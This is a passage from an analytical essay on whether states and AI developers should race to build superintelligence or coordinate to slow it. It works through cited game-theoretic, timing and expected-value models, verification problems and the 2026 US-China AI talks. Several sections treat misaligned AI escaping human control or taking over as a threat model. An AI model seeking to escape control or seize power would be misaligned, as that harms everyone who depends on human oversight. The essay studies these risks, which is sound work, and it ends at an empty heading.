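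Katzke and Futerman admit that a state might still rationally race. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China builds ASI, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers those outcomes equally bad will build, because 10% is less than 20%. But if a Chinese system also had a 10% chance of escaping control, holding back would carry only a 0.2 × 10% = 2% chance of extinction. By building, the government would accept five times the risk of extinction to avoid being dominated. The section "Losing to a rival as a catastrophe of its own" discusses whether domination is that bad.

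Their solution is for each side to give the other enough confidence that it isn't building ASI. They model the race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if the other does and to defect if the other defects. In their illustration, both sides get 10 if they cooperate and 1 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and its victim 0. If q is the chance that the other side cooperates, cooperating is better when

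10q > 2q + (1 − q),

that is, when q is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. They conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

Their own example about China is far more demanding, however. In it, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would not build ASI. Katzke and Futerman would say that the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If those raised the chance that racing ends in disaster to 50 percent, then 50 percent confidence would be enough. How reliable inspection has to be therefore depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is.

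### Could slowing down make ASI more dangerous?

Critics of a pause argue that safety research depends on progress in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give two reasons for this view. Researchers want to know how to control systems at least as capable as humans, and results from weaker systems may not carry over. Advanced systems might also do much of the safety research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and use it to align stronger systems. On this view, halting development would also halt much of the work that makes ASI safer, and r would be nearly as high as p_R.

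They reply first that researchers need time to study each generation of systems. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long with each generation before a stronger one replaces it, so they learn less from it. The second reply is that racing gives developers a reason to assign more people and AI labour to capabilities.

The second reply uses a model from Joseph Carlsmith, who distinguishes the level of capability that developers can handle safely from the level they have actually reached. Much safety research consists of tests meant to show when developers are about to exceed the safe level. These tests are useful only if developers can stop when warned, which they can't do while racing. These replies support slowing down, or pausing once systems are capable enough to help with safety research, better than they support an immediate and permanent halt.

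Computing power may also get cheaper while an agreement holds. If a treaty bans the largest training runs for ten years and the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget would buy 2⁵ = 32 times as much computing by the end, and better algorithms would get more out of each chip. If the treaty then collapsed, developers could jump several generations with no time to study the systems in between. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise a similar problem for attempts to hold ASI back by threatening to sabotage data centres. They note that developers may eventually be able to pass today's frontier without large data centres.

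Cheap computing would raise both h and f, because a jump is dangerous and small projects are hard to find. A treaty could limit the damage by also covering chip production, or by raising its ceiling in small steps, so that less unused computing power builds up. Either provision would make the treaty harder to negotiate. Cheap computing is a mild problem for an agreement that lasts two years and a severe one for an agreement that lasts thirty.

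### The safer developer's reason to race

Many developers say they need to lead because others would be less careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) gives three examples of this reasoning. Dario Amodei has argued that a place at the frontier gives Anthropic influence over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors, and Sam Altman sees an American-led system as the only hedge against authoritarian ones.

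The argument has a simple form. Suppose my system would be safe with probability π_self and my rival's with probability π_rival, and that the loser of the race gets nothing. Leaving out development costs, the expected values are

leading: π_self × W − (1 − π_self) × D

following: −(1 − π_rival) × D.

Subtracting the second from the first gives the reason to lead:

π_self × W + D × (π_self − π_rival).

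Tan calls the last term, the loss from extinction multiplied by the difference in the two sides' chances of success, the "saviour premium". Suppose one side thinks its chance is 92 percent and its rival's is 88, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 1,000. Leading is then worth 9.2 + 40 = 49.2 more to that side than letting its rival lead. If it comes to think extinction is ten times worse, the difference rises to 409.2. Even with no prize, the premium would be enough to make it race.

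A developer that fears extinction more has a stronger motive to race if it thinks it is the safer developer. Both sides can believe this at once. If each gives itself a 92 percent chance of developing superintelligence safely and gives the other 88 percent, both have the same strong reason to lead, though at least one is mistaken. Racing then leaves both with less time for safety work, so the actual chances may be worse than either side believes. If both sides agree that they are equally safe, the premium disappears and so does D, a result discussed in "What rivals do as the race unfolds".

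Tan connects this to the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and others described in 2016. When several well-meaning parties can each take a risky step alone, the party that most overestimates how well the step will go is the most likely to take it. So if a laboratory leads because it trusts its own safety work, that trust may be overconfidence.

But the premium compares leading only with following. Adding an agreement changes the picture. Here coordinating uses the earlier p_C of 5.9 percent and gets no credit for any benefits of a later ASI:

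| Loss from extinction (D) | Lead | Follow | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −70.8 | −120 | −59 |
| 10,000 | −790.8 | −1,200 | −590 |

A larger D increases both the advantage of leading over following and the advantage of coordinating over leading. Fear of extinction is a reason for the safer developer to race only if no good enough agreement is available. If p_C is 12.4 percent instead, coordinating scores −124 in the first row and comes last.

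A careful developer also needs a lead and must be willing to give some of it up. A company six months ahead could use those months for testing, but not if a rival has stolen its model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that AI companies can currently stop a determined state from stealing their models. The argument for a careful leader is therefore strongest when the developer has a long, secure lead and some outside evidence that its methods are safer, but few developers can show both.

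### Could the parties check on each other?

In the first example, each ten-point cut in the chance of failure lowers p_C by 1.3 points, so it matters a great deal whether the parties can detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but not so much that what they learn threatens its security. This is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and isn't integrated into the rest of the economy.

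Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general fails on both counts, but they think a project to build ASI would pass. It would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy depends on ASI yet. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and controls built into chips could add further checks. A state could also keep its military AI out of the inspected buildings to limit what inspectors learned about it.

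They admitted in December 2024 that the plan would be harder to carry out if developers could spread training across many sites or do it with far less computing power. Another difficulty is that satellites can detect a data centre but not what its chips are doing. A developer can use the same building to serve ordinary customers one month and train a stronger model the next, or to run thousands of AI agents that research their own successors. Inspectors would need to look inside, which again conflicts with secrecy.

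Inspection works best early on. According to Tan, if reliable monitoring shows that a rival is years away from a usable system, the leader can slow down. Near the end of the race, the same monitoring can speed it up, because a party that learns its rival is about to succeed may deploy an unsafe system first to avoid losing everything. Tan calls this "breakout" instability and suggests reducing it with a treaty that guarantees the loser a share of the benefits.

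In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, it can also be dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. Inspection could still be useful if it showed whether a rival had kept within a limit while revealing as little as possible about how close it was to ASI. It would also have to detect a violation early enough for the others to respond without rushing, so the limit would have to be well below the level at which a system becomes dangerous.

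Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement, and mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point. Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that states should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. Katzke and Futerman hope that such threats would rarely be necessary, because rational states that understood the danger would not want to cheat. That may be too optimistic, because a state that thinks its own methods are safe will see less danger in cheating.

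### What the United States and China settled in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at two summits in the autumn of 2026. After the first, in Washington in September, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Despite its name, the dialogue covers AI in general, not only ASI, because the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

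Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, ruled out anything more ambitious for now, writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

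The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's state news agency reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to keep AI always under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

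BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the United States had tightened limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the summit. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new limits were one of the strains on relations between the two countries.

None of these announcements limits how capable a system either country may build or provides for inspections. A rule about military decisions wouldn't prevent a company from training an ASI that has nothing to do with weapons. The incident channel could still help, because a government that sees something alarming in a rival's data centre can ask about it before assuming the worst. That would probably reduce h, the danger of the race after a failure, more than f, the chance of failure.

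The talks also show that an attempt to coordinate can fail at different stages. If negotiations end before anyone has slowed down, the parties have lost little, and the race that follows should be about as risky as it would have been anyway. The 15 percent risk in the first example fits an agreement that collapses after years of waiting. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that talks never produce an agreement, a 15 percent chance that they produce one that later collapses, and a 35 percent chance that it holds. Then

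p_C = 0.5 × 10% + 0.15 × 15% + 0.35 × 2% = 7.95%.

Trying to coordinate is safer than racing even though the attempt fails 65 percent of the time. If every failure carried the 15 percent risk, the chance of extinction from trying to coordinate (p_C) would be 10.45 percent, and racing would be slightly safer.

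## What delay costs people alive today

About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If a superintelligence under human control could cure most of what kills them, an agreement that postpones it by one year would lead to tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented. This is the most direct challenge to premise 4, the claim that coordinating gives up nothing of comparable size.

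### Surgery or Russian roulette

The best-known version of this argument comes from Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to establish that extinction would be an astronomical loss. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient with severe coronary disease who refuses the operation has a small risk of dying on any one day, but the risk adds up. Surgery is far more dangerous on the day but offers many healthy years if it works. Critics of AI development often prefer a comparison with Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because it implies that people who don't play are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

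In the paper, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. He left those of future generations for another paper, which he says he may never write.

His simplest model compares launching ASI now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose ASI cut everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

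(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

The general formula uses the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, m₀ and m₁, and weights for the quality of life before and after, q₀ and q₁. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

With a constant death rate, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so m₁/m₀ is 40/1,400. If life after ASI is also twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent. If ASI adds only 20 years of life and doesn't improve its quality, the limit is 33 percent. The 97 percent figure therefore depends on radical life extension, but even a modest medical advance would justify a risk most people would find shocking.

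### How long to wait

Most advocates of coordination want to delay ASI until it is safer, so the choice between now and never isn't the one they face. In Bostrom's second model, safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year while people go on dying at the old rate. Let r be the continuous rate at which the risk falls, which is about 0.105 if safety work removes 10 percent a year. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

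(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

With 10 percent progress a year, this is 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19 percent. Below that level, another year of safety work saves fewer people from a failed launch than die waiting for a successful one. The table shows the best delay for several starting risks, and its last column is calculated from the formula.

| Risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | Launch once the risk is below |
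|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 97% |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1% |

The delays in the 80 percent column are longest when safety work reduces risk at an intermediate rate. Waiting only adds deaths if safety work achieves nothing, and two years are enough if it removes 90 percent of the risk each year. A long delay makes sense only when progress is too slow to finish quickly but fast enough to justify the deaths that occur meanwhile.

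The model exaggerates the cost of a short delay, though. A constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, gives the right average remaining lifespan but the wrong timing of deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.77 percent of the world's population. Most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year wait. If the starting risk is 20 percent and safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, using a death rate of 0.77 percent lengthens the best delay from 8 months to about 11 years, when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent. The best delay is actually a little shorter, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age, but Bostrom's preference for short delays still depends considerably on assuming a constant 2.5 percent.

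### Discounting and the value of extra years

Many people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. They may also benefit less from the thousandth extra year than from the tenth. Bostrom adds these considerations one at a time, along with the possibility that life after ASI is better. The limits in the table below follow from his formulas, and the delays are results he reports for a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent progress a year.

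| Assumptions | Launching now beats never launching if the risk is below | Best delay |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after ASI is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting has the largest effect on the limit because it shrinks 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33, and the 40 years people already expect to 18. It has much less effect on the delay, which depends mainly on how fast safety improves.

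Bostrom adjusts only mildly for the diminishing value of extra years of life. He says few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them immediately. Yet someone with the degree of risk aversion he assumes would accept the same gamble with a 40 percent chance of death. He takes a typical value from health economics studies of how people trade off years of life, but those studies didn't cover trade-offs involving centuries.

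Some people think that a life of about 70 years is complete, and on that view ASI has much less to offer. Bostrom replies that long life seems unappealing mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them would die before a safer one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favors launching sooner.

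### Hurry first, pause later

In the models so far, safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom instead expects a burst of progress once AGI exists and researchers can work with the actual system. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and safety work removes 5 percent of the risk a year until then. The rate jumps to 70 percent a year for the first few months after AGI arrives, drops to 25 percent for another year and then falls back to 5 percent or less. The best pause before launch is about nine months if the risk starts at 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50 percent.

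If the decision-maker could also speed up the first stage, the best plan at either starting risk would be to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The plan relies on the burst of safety progress, which is a guess, and on someone being able to stop at the right moment.

Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later one that matters more. An exemption for national security could push the work into secret military projects. A temporary pause could become permanent, especially under a global agreement that leaves nowhere for development to continue, and the system enforcing it could become totalitarian. Bostrom is more comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety, since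 that pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

He gives no probabilities for these failures. They are also arguments against bad pauses more than against pausing in general, and several, such as secrecy and military control, are at least as likely in a race.

### Objections and replies

A surgery patient agrees to the risk, but an ASI launch would impose it on everyone, including people who had refused. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a launch should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls Bostrom's silence on the subject "shockingly elitist". In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied to a similar complaint that analyzing the options can inform a patient's decision without taking it away. That is true, but Bostrom's model averages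 over people who would choose differently from one another, so it can't show that a launch is in each person's interest.

Häggström also doubts that the model captures what people want. He thinks few ordinary people would say they'd accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Jan Kulveit similarly argued on LessWrong that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end and life to remain understandable. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis he had set aside.

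The most heated dispute was over the paper's exclusion of future people. One commenter called its moral perspective "deeply sociopathic" and argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom said he would not endorse the perspective all things considered, but thought it deserved consideration alongside others. He added that governments in practice care much more about their living citizens than about people who might exist millennia from now. Häggström regards this kind of defence as a way to publish a reckless conclusion without taking responsibility for it. The paper states its restriction in the subtitle and denies that the analysis supports any particular policy, but it also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

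Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simplest model would justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model does not show that a 97 percent risk is acceptable, and that saying so could be highly misleading. It shows only that life expectancy rises under the stated assumptions, and it ignores how the gains are distributed. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology proceed. Even so, the comparison has the odd implication that anyone who cares even slightly about the future should prefer the certain death of 97 percent of people to a 97 percent chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

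Even if the launch succeeds, the average benefit depends on who receives the treatment. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires received it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, and launching would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about one in 78,000. This is an extreme case, since new medicines do tend to spread, but the model assumes that everyone benefits.

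Several readers complained that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without ASI. Bostrom agrees that such progress would justify a longer wait. In his example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years for ASI would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. An agreement that stops ASI but allows AI systems built for medical research would therefore lose far fewer lives than one would expect from the 170,000 deaths a day.

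### When future generations count

One LessWrong reader rebuilt Bostrom's timing model to test how much its results depend on leaving out future people. The reader assumed that everyone would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, and calculated the longest delay this would allow. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the delay rises from 8 months to 11 years. People alive today could still expect to live 1,008 years, instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent. If they would give up half of their life expectancy, the delay is at least 28 years in every scenario.

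The reader admits that the method is crude, but it shows that giving a little weight to future people removes most of the reason to hurry. The reader also found a misprint in the paper's table, which gives the best delay as 14.3 years for a starting risk of 95 percent and 1 percent progress a year. The correct figure is 31.4 years.

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should compare the risk from ASI with the other extinction risks that build up during a delay. Binder (2021) models this tradeoff in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. In the model, the best time to launch is when further waiting would add as much risk from other dangers as it would remove from ASI. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1 percent risk of extinction a year, and safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining ASI risk each year. If the ASI risk starts at 20 percent, humanity should wait 29 years,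 until that risk has fallen to about 0.9 percent.

Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a few percent risk of extinction, for example if other dangers are large or safety progress is slow. Selfish actors should accept more risk, since they will die anyway if they wait too long. Better safety techniques could backfire by persuading these actors to launch superintelligence sooner.

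### How much risk is growth worth?

Delay postpones economic growth as well as longer life. Bostrom summarises a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra income becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose the AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. Today's income is 1, life at that income is worth 6, and extinction is worth 0. The planner should stop once another year of growth adds less than 1 percent of what extinction would destroy.

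If life is worth 6 + ln(income), each year of growth adds 0.1. The planner stops when life is worth 10, because a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction then means an expected loss of 0.1, as much as growth adds. This takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the total risk of extinction has reached 33 percent.

Now suppose that the AI and its dangers are the same, but life is worth 7 − 1/income, so no amount of money can raise its value above 7. The planner then stops after about four and a half years, when incomes are 57 percent higher and the total risk is just over 4 percent.

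Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life remain valuable to people who are already rich. If AI doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years, Bostrom's first rule would permit a risk of up to 50 percent even if the extra income were worthless.

In earlier work, Jones argued that people value safety more as they get richer, so it can be right to hold back growth to make them safer. In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner used the same idea to argue instead that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances, because societies would sooner be rich enough to spend heavily on safety. But the United States is already one of the richest countries, so on Jones's reasoning, higher incomes are a weak reason for it to accept a risk of extinction, and longer lives are a stronger one.

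### Building ASI and racing to build it first

Someone can want humanity to build ASI eventually and still oppose a race. The value of a successful launch is a reason to build it at some point, but only the benefits of having it sooner are a reason to hurry.

Take the earlier figures of 10 percent for p_R and 5.9 percent for p_C, and suppose that coordinating delays ASI by five years. If a successful launch gives everyone then alive 1,400 more years, a person can expect 0.9 × 1,400 = 1,260 years from racing. At the actual death rate, about 96.2 percent of people survive the delay, so coordinating gives

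0.962 × 0.941 × 1,400 + 5 ≈ 1,272 years.

Coordinating is slightly better, and remains so for delays of up to about six years. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent, coordinating gives only 1,167 years and racing is better. On these figures, people who care only about those now alive could reasonably disagree about a five-year pause even if they agree on whether ASI is worth having.

The case for speed also does little to show that any particular country should come first. A cure for cancer would work just as well if a rival's ASI discovered it, provided the rival shared it. If one country stopped and a rival six months behind carried on, the delay would lead to about 31 million deaths, or 0.4 percent of humanity, but adding half a percentage point to the risk of extinction would cause more deaths in expectation. A country that expects its rival to withhold the cures has a further reason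 to race, but that reason comes from fear of losing to the rival.

Racing also makes it harder to follow Bostrom's advice to pause near the end of development. He notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead, while the best pauses in his scenario last from nine months to over a year, so no developer could take one alone without losing its lead. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are about to appear, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

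## Losing to a rival as a catastrophe of its own

A government can fear extinction and still race if it thinks losing would be almost as bad. In the worst loss that racers describe, a rival, usually an authoritarian state, uses ASI to rule the world permanently.

### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this argument its best-known form in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He argues that billions of automated scientists could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares the result to the Gulf War, when Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but an American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as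 decisive, and a few months might be enough if AI were rapidly improving itself. He adds that nuclear weapons wouldn't protect the loser, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

He then argues that China could win. It builds power stations much faster than the United States does, and American laboratories guard their algorithms and models so poorly that China could steal them.

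A Chinese victory might be permanent. Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings, but a robot army and police force would obey one leader, and AI could check every citizen for signs of dissent. Aschenbrenner says he defends democracy because he doesn't know which values are right and wants a system that can correct its mistakes.

He considers a treaty fanciful. Arms control was stable in the 1980s because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, the first party to cheat could win everything.

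His alternative is for the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and use some of it for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical moment. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer to share the benefits with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepted limits on dangerous AI.

Aschenbrenner is therefore also disputing premise 3, since he thinks a comfortable lead would make ASI safer. But while a country can choose to race, the size of its lead depends partly on how its rivals respond. If a few months can be decisive, a leader that wants to pause for six months must be well over six months ahead. That is why he emphasizes preventing theft so much.

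Rendall and colleagues object that the plan requires China to let the United States finish first without starting a preventive war. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or overthrow the Chinese government with tolerable losses. It would also have to want a safety regime, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether ASI is aligned. China might not trust the promise of non-interference either. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) note in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that American promises to use ASI only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

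### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei describes much the same danger in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Today's autocrats depend on people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Drone armies, total surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI strategists would remove that limit. He fears a global dictatorship, but also thinks a balance of power could end badly. The world might split into blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government too strong for its people to overthrow. An American victory would not help people inside such a bloc if the United States then kept Aschenbrenner's promise of non-interference.

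Amodei wants democracies to gain a lead mainly by slowing China down. He wants them to stop selling it chips and chip-making equipment, because he thinks China is several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity. Democracies could then use the extra time to build AI more carefully.

*Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips, coordinate safety rules and defend one another. They would deny chips to adversaries but gradually admit any country that met their standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. The paper says a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

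In January he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he was calling for a slowdown and hoping that authoritarian governments would eventually join it.

### Why some philosophers compare tyranny with extinction

Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe can include permanent tyranny, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also includes a dystopia humanity can never escape. If extinction is so bad mostly because it would destroy a vast future, a tyranny that lasted as long as humanity would ruin much of that future too. Whether it would be better or worse than extinction depends on whether most lives under it would be worth living.

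How bad domination by a rival is compared with extinction depends heavily on whether the tyranny is permanent. A thousand years of oppression followed by recovery would take up only a millionth of a billion-year future. Someone who counts future generations can roughly rate domination against extinction by multiplying the chance that the tyranny lasts forever by the share of the future's value it would destroy. If a rival's rule has a 40 percent chance of becoming permanent, and would then destroy half the future's value, domination is 20 percent as bad as extinction. A rating of 100 percent could mean that the tyranny is certain to be permanent and that life under it is no better than no life at all.

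### Weighing one catastrophe against the other

Return to the earlier figures, with a prize (W) of 10 and a loss from extinction (D) of 1,000. Suppose a country that races has an 80 percent chance of winning, a 10 percent chance of being dominated by its rival and a 10 percent chance of ending in extinction. Trying to coordinate carries a 5.9 percent chance of extinction and a chance d of domination, because the rival may cheat or may win a later race. Let k be the badness of domination as a share of the badness of extinction. The expected values are

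racing: 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 0.1 × k × 1,000 = −92 − 100k

coordinating: −0.059 × 1,000 − d × k × 1,000 = −59 − 1,000kd.

They are equal when d = 0.1 + 0.033/k.

| Badness of domination compared with extinction | Payoff of losing (L) | Expected value of racing | Racing is better if coordinating carries a chance of domination above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −200 | −112 | 26.5% |
| 50% | −500 | −142 | 16.6% |
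| 100% | −1,000 | −192 | 13.3% |

The 5.9 percent figure assumes that an attempt at agreement fails 30 percent of the time and that failure leads to a race with a 15 percent risk of extinction. So there is a 0.3 × 0.85 = 25.5 percent chance that the attempt fails and somebody wins the later race. If the rival wins half of those races, d is about 12.8 percent, and coordinating is better at all three ratings. If the rival always wins, perhaps because it cheated and nobody noticed in time, d is 25.5 percent, and racing is better at ratings of 50 and 100 percent. Fear of domination is therefore a much stronger objection to an agreement that lets a cheater get far ahead than to one that doesn't.

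Astronomical stakes now add little to the case for coordinating. If D is ten times larger and the ratings stay the same, the thresholds rise only to 30.1, 18.0 and 14.0 percent, because domination has become ten times worse too. The strong version of the argument, that any chance of extinction is unacceptable because it would destroy the future, helps even less. Any chance of unending tyranny may be unacceptable for the same reason, and racing and coordinating each carry some chance of both. How much the badness of losing matters also depends on the choice a country faces, and in one model discussed in "What each rival should do in a single decision" it doesn't change the threshold for racing.

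### Would the winner really dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by granting the racers' assumptions, including the assumption that AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that racing would be a bad choice even then, because it increases several dangers at once:

- Misaligned AGI could take control.
- A group could misuse AGI that obeys it.
- A country that expected to lose could start a preventive war.
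- Repeated disruptions could add up to a collapse of society.
- Competition could push people to hand more and more power to AI systems.

Solving alignment would remove only the first danger, and several of them could strike long after somebody had won. Many of the remedies are also political. Laws and arms agreements need time and public debate, and a secretive race allows little of either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are especially worried about nuclear weapons. If a government merely believes that its rival's AI can locate its submarines and missiles, it has a reason to fire first in a crisis. (Katzke and Futerman's warnings about war and democracy are similar.)

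They also question whether the leader would gain a decisive advantage. Dominance may depend on the distance between rivals rather than on who reaches some level first. If AI progress consisted of numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A large lead is hard to keep, because the country behind can steal the leader's model, train its own on the leader's outputs or attack the leader's data centres. Military strength also requires large numbers of weapons, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. AI that improves itself might create a large lead, but it would also be more likely to escape control, in which case no country would dominate.

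These doubts reduce both the expected benefit of winning and the expected harm of losing. Suppose that in the example above only one defeat in five leads to domination, and the others do the loser no harm. Coordinating is then better at all three ratings, even if the rival wins every race that follows a failed agreement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last argument is that a country's choice affects what its rivals do. In 2025 they saw little sign of a real race, since researchers still moved between countries and many leading models were free to download. If the United States races anyway, China may conclude that it has to race too. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's story of a struggle for national survival helps bring about the dangerous world it describes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend cooperation on safety research and enforceable agreements on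 what safe development requires, which could include a joint decision not to build AGI. They point out that effective agreements would also reduce the risk of being dominated, which is the main reason for racing.

This table combines the four payoff tables they use to summarise the case. Each row adds another part of their argument and shows one country's resulting payoffs.

| Argument added | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
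|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the racers' view) | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous than it seems | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation has benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The racers see the game as a prisoner's dilemma, but by the last row it is a stag hunt, in which each side does better by holding back if its rival does too. The payoffs are meant only to rank the outcomes.

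In all four rows, though, racing is still better than holding back against a rival that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is. Their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest therefore depends on how open each government is to persuasion. They also note that their numbers may be too favorable to racing, because extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance.

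### Survivors abroad and tyrants at home

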